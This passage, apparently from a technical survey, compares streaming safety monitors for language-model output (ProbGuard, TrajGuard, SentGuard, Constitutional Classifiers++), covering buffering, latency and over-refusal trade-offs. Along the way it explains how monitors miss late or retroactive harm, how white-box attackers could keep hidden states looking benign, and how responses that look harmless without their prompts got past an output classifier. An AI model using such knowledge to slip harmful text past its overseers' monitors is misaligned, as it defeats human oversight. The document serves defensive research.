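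AERIC needs much less computation than Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. In a test on 63 harmful prompts, with answers of up to 64 tokens and everything running on one graphics card, AERIC added 2.34% to the average generation time (about 27 milliseconds per response), while Qwen3Guard added 79.40% (about 924 milliseconds). A provider could run Qwen3Guard on separate hardware alongside the chat model, so users might not wait that much longer, but it would still have to pay for the extra computation.

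### ProbGuard: a forecast from ten steps

Hidden states differ between models, so a monitor that reads them is hard to reuse across models. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using next-token probabilities instead. It is a language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters that receives the prompt and the 50 most likely candidates for each response token so far.

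It combines these candidates into one vector. If $\bar{p}_{ij}$ is the probability of candidate $j$ at step $i$, rescaled so that the 50 add up to one, and $e_{ij}$ is the list of numbers that represents that candidate inside ProbGuard, then

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar{p}_{ij}\, e_{ij}.$$

Suppose the mystery app's model gives "The" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%, and then writes "The". A text classifier receives only "The", while ProbGuard receives a mixture of both words, which is evidence that the model came close to refusing.

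Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard to predict the risk that a prefix leads to unsafe text. For each training prefix, which was 5 to 15 tokens long, they sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens and used the share that a judge model classified as unsafe as the target. StreamGuard's target is also estimated from sampled continuations, but ProbGuard's continuations come from the model that wrote the prefix.

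ProbGuard's accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target. On Qwen3-8B's responses to one collection of prompts, the largest ProbGuard model scored 0.014 after ten tokens, while the best competitor, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, scored 0.115. The comparison favours ProbGuard because Qwen3Guard was trained to judge the text so far, not to forecast harm. StreamGuard, which was also trained to forecast, isn't among the 13 competitors.

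A control experiment comes closer to the central question. Huang and colleagues trained versions that received different inputs but had the same targets:

| Input | Brier score, Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens | 0.0159 | 0.0286 | 0.0055 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0227 | 0.0043 |
| Hidden states | 0.0886 | not usable | not usable |

The version that read only visible tokens did almost as well. On Qwen3-8B, it achieved about 98% of ProbGuard's improvement over Qwen3Guard. So most of the gain came from learning to forecast, and the probabilities reduced the remaining error by 11% to 22%, depending on the model. On a second measure, which compares average predicted and actual risks within bands, the visible-token version did better for two of the three models.

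The hidden states probably gave a poor result because the probe couldn't extract the information in them. A model computes its probabilities from its last hidden state, so that state must contain whatever the probabilities reveal.

Huang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on 1,200 jailbreak attempts against Qwen3-8B. Without a defence, 550 attempts succeeded, compared with nine when the largest ProbGuard judged each response after ten tokens. The paper doesn't report how often ProbGuard wrongly stops responses to harmless requests, and a guard that stopped every response at token ten would also score very well on this test.

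### What can ten tokens show about token 300?

The first ten tokens of a response mostly show whether the model is going to answer. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to agreeing and refusing openings. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first few tokens to classify the prompt.

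Much of the evidence exists even before the model starts writing. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (2026) describes probes that read a small Llama model's hidden states at that point and distinguished harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.989. ProbGuard also receives the prompt, so an accurate forecast at token ten may depend little on the response.

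ProbGuard's error changes little as the response grows. For the largest version, the Brier score fell from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Some of this error can't be removed, because the target is itself an estimate from 16 rollouts. Those estimates differed from estimates based on 128 rollouts by about 0.071, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.005. A test before the first response token would show how much of the forecast's accuracy comes from the prompt, but the paper doesn't include one.

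Such a forecast can still help with late harm. Suppose a reader asks for the ending and the model agrees, but first writes 120 tokens about the hotel. If 15 of 16 rollouts reach the murderer's name, the risk at token ten is about 94%, and ProbGuard could stop the response more than 100 tokens before the onset.

A monitor that makes its only decision at token ten will miss late spoilers when the request leaves the ending open and only one response in ten will drift into a spoiler. Even a perfect forecast gives each response a 10% chance of a spoiler, so they all pass at a threshold of 20%, and the monitor doesn't check them again. The rollouts also miss harm that begins after their 512-token limit, so those responses count as safe.

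Huang and colleagues tested no prefix longer than 20 tokens, so it's unclear whether ProbGuard would still work at token 120. FriendliAI's *ProbGuard 0.6b*, a hosted copy of the model card, recommends combining ProbGuard with a check on the response in high-risk applications.

### ShieldHead and TrajGuard

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small neural network to the last layer of a chat model. The network scores the text so far at every token, and the last token's score serves as the score for the whole text. The network took 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 for the eight-billion-parameter model it monitored.

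ShieldHead's training data had labels only for whole prompts and responses, so each token started with the label of the text it came from. During training, the researchers kept one average hidden state for tokens that the classifier confidently classified as safe and another for those it confidently classified as unsafe. They then shifted each token's label towards the class whose average was closer to the token's hidden state, which reduces the number of harmless words labelled unsafe.

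With Gemma 2 9B, ShieldHead reached an average F1 of 84.3 on two response benchmarks, about the same as WildGuard's 84.1. The token-level evidence is much weaker. Xuan and colleagues labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 prompt–response pairs, and ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7 on them. Flagging every token as unsafe would have given 78.6, because 65% were unsafe.

TrajGuard follows the path of the hidden states over time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, recorded a model's states for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions and fitted a region to each group. While the model writes a response, TrajGuard calculates how far its state is from the centre of each region, taking the region's spread into account. For layer $l$ at token $t$, the risk score is

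$$r_{l,t} = d^{\text{benign}}_{l,t} - d^{\text{malicious}}_{l,t}.$$

A positive score means the state is closer to the malicious instructions. TrajGuard smooths the scores over eight tokens, averages them over eight layers and smooths them again. After three consecutive high scores, it pauses generation and asks the chat model itself to judge the prompt and prefix. If the verdict is "safe", TrajGuard resets the score to zero and the response continues.

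Across 12 types of attack, TrajGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%, depending on the model. Its false positive rate on harmless requests was about 1% with the judge and 18.4% without it. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.5% of scores on harmless text would exceed it. That limit seems to apply to individual scores, and a whole response contains many scores, so the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is higher.

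The judge alone, called every 40 tokens, had the same 1% false positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per response, compared with 190 milliseconds for the full system. Reading the hidden states therefore saves time. It is unclear whether it also catches harm earlier, because the paper gives no attack success rate for the judge alone. The judge relies mainly on the response text, so it may cancel a correct alarm based on the hidden states if the harm has not yet appeared in the text.

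### Does the signal come from the prompt or from the ending?

An early alarm on a harmful request could be triggered by at least three things: the request itself, the model's compliance, or a harmful passage the model is about to write. Only the last would be specific to the ending of the response.

AERIC's timing points to the first two. It flagged 206 HarmBench responses from Qwen3-8B within 64 tokens, 184 of them by token 8. A monitor that reacted to an approaching onset should raise alarms at more varied points, unless the harm always began in the first sentence or two. The training data may have encouraged early alarms, since the harmful sentences in FineHarm also tend to start early. The risk head would then have been trained on few responses in which harm began after a long safe opening.

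AERIC probably doesn't rely on the prompt alone, though. A monitor that repeated the prompt's label would falsely flag the 37.5% of safe responses in FineHarm that answer harmful prompts. AERIC falsely flagged at most 10% of safe responses in the calibration data, yet it flagged 89.8% of the harmful responses in their first 16 tokens. If the calibration data have roughly the same mix as the full dataset, AERIC must also have used signs of refusal or compliance.

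ShieldHead's training data also discourage it from simply repeating the prompt's label, because 12,946 of the 21,302 responses to unsafe prompts were safe. But only 27 of the 16,674 responses to safe prompts were harmful. The data therefore contain almost no examples of an innocent-looking prompt followed by harm, which is the case that matters most for a disguised jailbreak.

TrajGuard provides the best evidence that a signal develops during the response. At the end of the prompt, the model's internal states for jailbreak attempts often overlapped with those for benign requests. The jailbreak states then drifted towards the malicious region during the response, and in Llama 2 the average score took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold. The prompt stayed the same, so something about the response must have changed the score.

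The drift in the model's internal state may follow the text rather than precede it. Liu and colleagues write that the intent becomes visible as the model produces concrete steps, which a text classifier could also read. TrajGuard detected harm on average between tokens 18 and 86, depending on the attack, but the start of the harm wasn't marked, so these averages don't show whether detection came before or after it. In the paper's example, the alarm came after token 16, when the harmful subject had already been stated in the response.

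The attacks in this test were also less well disguised than the overlap suggests. Qwen3Guard, filtering only the prompts, reduced the average attack success rate to between 7% and 9%, and on Mistral it did slightly better than TrajGuard. On the Cipher test set, however, Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the prompts, and Qwen3Guard left an average success rate of 19%, compared with 14% for TrajGuard. Here the model's state or the text it produced contained signs of harm that the prompt filters missed.

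None of the four studies compares harmful and safe responses to the same prompt at a fixed distance before the onset. AERIC's residual head comes closest because it was trained on such pairs, but its developers tested its contribution only on completed responses. De Negri and colleagues' work on repetition loops shows that a hidden state can sometimes signal a failure more than 100 tokens in advance. But a loop may build up gradually, whereas a spoiler can start with a single word choice.

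### Moving a monitor to another model

A monitor trained on one model's hidden states won't work on another model whose states have a different length or arrangement. Xuan and colleagues train a separate ShieldHead for each model, which takes less than an hour for Llama 3.1 8B. Average F1 on responses ranges from about 80 to 85, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues' method also works on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with an average attack success rate of 5%, but they had to build new reference regions for it.

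AERIC's recipe worked for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, again with separately trained monitors. Early-alarm rates on HarmBench differed between the two models, at 64.4% and 46.6%, so a provider can't assume similar coverage after changing models. It would have to recalibrate, even if training takes minutes.

ProbGuard transfers more easily because it converts each candidate token into text and then into its own representation. In the comparison of inputs, a version trained with Qwen3-8B also gave accurate forecasts for Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The very low error on Gemma is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, since Qwen3Guard's streaming version scored 0.010 there without any training on forecasts. This was probably because Gemma rarely produced harmful answers, so a prediction near zero was usually right. The ProbGuard version that read only visible tokens also transferred, with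 a somewhat larger error on Llama 3, and it doesn't need access to the generating model.

Public weights also help attackers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and the monitor could search for prompts that keep the hidden states in the benign region while the text turns harmful. They didn't test such an attack.

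## What is gained by holding text back or reading the whole response?

A monitor that reads a model's internal state still has no access to tokens the model hasn't chosen. A service can address this by showing text after a slight delay, so that the classifier judges each token together with some of the real text that follows.

Suppose the mystery app keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer, where the classifier can read them but the user can't. Token 120 appears on the screen only after the model has written token 160 and the classifier has approved the text up to that point. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the buffer delays each token by 40/50 = 0.8 seconds. The user notices the delay mainly as a slower start, because the text then arrives at its normal speed. When the response ends, the app can release the last 40 tokens together.

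If the classifier has to read $d$ harmful tokens before it flags the response, and the buffer holds $B$ tokens, then

$$\text{exposure} = \max(0,\; d - B).$$

In the 200-token response whose spoiler begins at token 121, suppose the classifier recognises the spoiler at token 125. Because the buffer holds back 40 tokens, the user has read only about 85 when the response stops, all of them harmless. If the classifier needed 60 harmful tokens to recognise the spoiler, the user would see 20 of them. If it never recognised the spoiler, the buffer would only delay the spoiler by 0.8 seconds.

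With a buffer, the app also doesn't have to guess from a suspicious opening whether a response will turn harmful. Without one, stopping early is worthwhile only if the prefix risk exceeds $C/(C+h)$, where $C$ is the harm done by a false stop and $h$ is the harm done by what the user receives before a later stop. If the buffer holds back all of the harmful text, $h$ is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. The app can let all 100 responses with the example opening continue and stop only the ten that turn into spoilers. But every reader waits 0.8 seconds, including the 90 who get safe responses.

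Retroactive harm requires a much longer buffer. If the list of suspects ends at token 60 and the clue "I put the murderer first" comes at token 180, a 40-token buffer releases the whole list long before the clue appears. The app would have to hold back more than 120 tokens, a delay of over 2.4 seconds, to keep even the end of the list off the screen. If five clues are spread over the whole response, the app can be sure of hiding them all only by holding back the whole response, which means a delay of 4 seconds for 200 tokens and 40 seconds for 2,000.

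### Checking before release

Holding text back helps only if the monitor checks it before release. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studied this for a very simple kind of rule, which blocks a response once two fixed text patterns have both appeared in it. The monitor tracks how much of each pattern it has matched, so it doesn't have to rescan the text. Frost proved that this monitor always withholds the same chunk as a full rescan would, wherever the chunk boundaries fall, and found no mismatch in 101,653 test cases.

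Rescanning only the last few chunks wouldn't be enough, because the beginning and end of a pattern can be any distance apart. The same applies to a learned classifier. A 40-token buffer limits what the user sees, but the classifier should still read the response from the beginning.

Later text can change whether even a fixed pattern matches. In Frost's example, the rule looks for the whole words "color" and "shape". The text "color" matches, but it stops matching if the next letter makes it "colors". Frost's monitor checks only the text it has so far, so it would block a response at "shape" even if the next letter would have made it "shapes". Waiting for one more character would prevent that false stop. The example also includes a small case of retroactive harm, since "color" is already on the screen when the monitor withholds "shape".

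### Waiting for the end of a clause

A fixed buffer can end in the middle of a thought. *SentGuard* divides the response at punctuation marks instead. Its splitter cuts at commas as well as full stops, so its "sentences" are often clauses and average about 10 tokens. While the model writes one chunk, a classifier with about four billion parameters judges the response up to the end of the previous chunk. The service shows the previous chunk only if the response up to that point passes.

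The short spoiler from the reading app would have three chunks: "The story opens in a seaside hotel.", "Everyone suspects the doctor," and "but the gardener did it." The classifier checks each whole clause before the user sees any of it, so it doesn't have to predict what follows "gardener". It can also allow the safe version, "but the gardener finds a second letter".

The researchers trained the classifier on StreamSafe, a dataset of 8,900 complete conversations that they expanded into about 61,500 examples. In each harmful response, a label marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. The researchers took up to two prefixes ending before that sentence and labelled them safe. They labelled the complete response unsafe, along with up to three prefixes ending just after the point where harm appears. From each safe response, they used one early prefix and the complete text. A third label,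 "uncertain", covers prefixes that show signs of risk without enough evidence for a firm verdict.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the classifier flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within two chunks, and it wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. However, *SentGuard* counts chunks from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins. If the harm begins in the tenth chunk, a flag in the second counts as a success, even though the text was still harmless. The main results also treat "uncertain" as a reason to stop, which makes such early flags more likely. On StreamSafe, the classifier flagged 89.75% of harmful responses within two chunks, or roughly 20 tokens. StreamSafe's labels show where the harm begins, so the researchers could have measured how many of these flags came too early, but the paper doesn't report this.

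Training on prefixes as well as complete responses, rather than complete responses alone, raised the share of harmful WildGuardTest responses flagged within two chunks from 61.27% to 88.73%. The paper says this isn't just the effect of a lower threshold, because the improvement persists at later chunks. But a classifier that flagged everything more readily would also catch more at later chunks, so the comparison would be more convincing with false-positive rates for both versions.

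A chunk can also be too short. According to a copy of the model card hosted by FriendliAI, the classifier may block harmless responses that restate a harmful topic before declining. For example, the app might write, "You want to know which of the six guests committed the murder. I won't give that away." The classifier checks the first sentence before the app has written the refusal. This can happen even when the service lets "uncertain" chunks through, according to the card, which lists no error rate. Holding back one more chunk would often let the classifier check the refusal too, and would add about 0.2 seconds of delay for 10 tokens.

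### How long does the user wait?

*SentGuard* estimates the delay by replaying responses in a simulation. An average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each verdict took 36 milliseconds. Stopping after every chunk to wait for a verdict would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. When the model wrote the next chunk during each check, the added time was 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens a second, and 102.5 milliseconds at 320.

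These figures measure how much later the response finishes. The first words are delayed more, because the model must finish a chunk before the classifier can judge it. At 50 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds to write and another 36 to check.

The simulation's formula also uses an average chunk length, which hides short pauses. A chunk such as "However," may have only two tokens, and a model generating 100 tokens a second finishes it in 20 milliseconds, before the previous verdict is ready. Verdicts might also take longer on a busy server.

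The published model may also be slower than the simulated one. According to the paper, the classifier writes its verdict before its evidence, so the service can act on the first few tokens. The model card on FriendliAI shows the evidence first, in which case the service would have to wait for it. The card's sample code also splits text only at the ends of sentences, not at commas, although the card notes that the choice of splitter affects when harm is detected.

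### What cloud providers offer

Large cloud providers let their customers choose between a delay and the risk that users see harmful text. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service buffers one or more chunks of the response by default and checks them before sending them to the user. AWS says this synchronous mode adds some delay but is more accurate. In the asynchronous mode, described in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the model responds while the check continues in the background.

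Chunk size is sometimes adjustable. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), which documents agents in its European Sovereign Cloud, gives a default of one check every 50 characters, or 12 to 13 tokens at about four characters per token. That is slightly more than a SentGuard chunk. Larger intervals mean fewer checks, each on a longer piece of text. But these chunks can end anywhere, so the classifier may have to judge "but the gardener" without the rest of the clause.

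Microsoft's Azure service has a similar pair of modes. According to Microsoft's *content streaming*, the default mode buffers the response and returns it in chunks, while the "Asynchronous Filter" has no buffer. Without the buffer, the warning about a violation arrives within about 1,000 characters of the harmful text. That could be some 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing at 50 tokens a second. "The gardener did it" is only 19 characters, so it could appear in full before the warning.

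Microsoft (2023) acknowledged when it introduced the asynchronous filter that users might see harmful text that the default mode would have blocked, and it limited the feature to approved customers. Microsoft now offers the filter to everyone. Applications that use it have to be able to remove text from the screen, although the user may already have read that text.

In the buffered modes, the provider withholds a chunk it recognises as harmful. But a list of suspects that passed the classifier ten chunks earlier stays on the screen in either mode.

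### Reading the response with its prompt

For some responses, seeing the prompt helps a classifier more than waiting for later text. If a reader asks "Was it the gardener?" and the app answers "Yes", the answer is a spoiler only when read with the question. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier read only the response, so it would have missed this however long it waited. Testers later got past it with responses that looked harmless without their prompts.

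In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the separate prompt and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then the prompt together with the response as it grows. To compare the two designs, the researchers paid testers to look for attacks that worked on many questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

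The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, which is about half the rate. The difference could be due to chance. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier also used a larger language model to judge responses, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement. These experiments don't use matched pairs, so they don't show how much the classifier relies on the prompt when it should rely on the response.

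### Smoothing and two stages

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older system. The final design saves money with a linear probe that reads the protected model's activations at every layer. Cunningham and colleagues trained it to average its raw scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

A raw score $z$ above zero means "probably harmful". If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6, the average over all 16 is about −3.4, so the spike has little effect. But averaging also delays detection. If the scores jump from −4 to +4 when the harmful text begins, the average doesn't reach zero until the eighth harmful token. An eight-token buffer would hide this delay by holding text back for 0.16 seconds. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and needs only one stored number.

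The training loss also gives more weight to tokens with high scores, as in Ant Group's SingProbe, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the response later becomes harmful. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each made attacks less successful, and using both worked best.

The probe scores every exchange but can't block one by itself. When its score is high enough, it passes the exchange to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their raw scores:

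$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. Because a flag from the probe leads only to a second check, the researchers could set its threshold low. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. As in FreoStream, harm that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

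The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the older design, and the vulnerability rate is per thousand attempts.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
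| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Refusals changed less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

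The last system's vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so it is weak evidence that this system is better than the intermediate ones. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is better evidence of progress, although the questions and payments changed between rounds.

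None of these systems is unbreakable. No tester found an attack that got the last one to answer all eight questions in substantial detail. But experts outside the paid programme found such attacks on the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### Does reading the whole response solve the problem?

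Some classifiers wrongly stop far fewer safe responses when they read to the end. The eight-billion-parameter full-response version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3 on complete StreamSafe responses. The test set has 517 unsafe or uncertain responses and 683 safe ones, so an F1 that high means the classifier wrongly flagged at most 51 safe responses, or 7.5%. When the *SentGuard* researchers ran it after every chunk, it wrongly flagged 45.39% of safe responses at least once. Unless the two tests treated its borderline label differently, the increase came from judging unfinished text and having many chances to make a mistake. The streaming version, which the Qwen Team trained on prefixes, wrongly flagged 12.59% of safe responses.

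Reading the complete text helps less on standard benchmarks. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard has an average F1 of 83.6 when it classifies full responses and 81.0 when it classifies them as a stream.

Wang and colleagues got a different result on jailbroken responses with the smallest versions, which have 0.6 billion parameters. They ran this comparison as a baseline for FreoStream, so neither version includes FreoStream's verifier.

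| Measure | Full response, GPT-4o | Streaming, GPT-4o | Full response, DeepSeek-R1 | Streaming, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ReNeLLM | 16.83% | 11.49% | 6.14% | 4.25% |
| Attack success, EquaCode | 2.69% | 4.03% | 1.24% | 1.65% |
| Attack success, DeepInception | 28.31% | 16.87% | 25.90% | 15.06% |
| Attack success, WordGame | 73.25% | 36.31% | 31.98% | 13.45% |
| Average attack success | 30.27% | 17.18% | 16.32% | 8.60% |
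| Average over-refusal | 17.09% | 28.37% | 15.68% | 19.38% |

The full-response version let through nearly twice as many attacks as the streaming version, even though it had more text to judge. Much of the difference in the GPT-4o results comes from the WordGame test set. Without it, the full-response version would let through an average of 15.9% of attacks and the streaming version 10.8%.

The full-response version classified the whole answer, so lateness can't explain its misses. The comparison doesn't penalise the streaming version for lateness either, because GPT-5 counted every blocked response as safe, however late the block came. The real exposure could therefore be higher than 17.18%.

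Implicit meaning is a better explanation for WordGame. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard let 68.79% of those attacks through when it read only the prompt and 73.25% when it also read the response, so reading the response didn't help. The responses did contain evidence of harm, since YuFeng-XGuard, another full-response classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, let through only 22.29%. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped Qwen3Guard with these responses, but different training might have.

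The versions also differ in how readily they flag a response. The streaming version blocked more attacks and more acceptable answers, which is what a lower threshold would do. It can also flag a response at almost every token, whereas the full-response version judges it only once. Model size involved a similar trade-off. With GPT-4o, the eight-billion-parameter streaming version let more attacks through than the smallest one but refused far fewer acceptable answers. To separate this effect from the ability to understand a response, Wang and colleagues would have had to compare attack success for the streaming and full-response versions at the same over-refusal rate.

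At the published settings, the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a service receives 100 jailbroken answers for every 1,000 acceptable answers on sensitive subjects. With the GPT-4o rates, the streaming version would stop about 13 more harmful answers than the full-response version, but it would also block about 113 more acceptable ones. The streaming version would be better only if missing a harmful answer were more than about nine times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, even without counting the harmful text that users read before each block.
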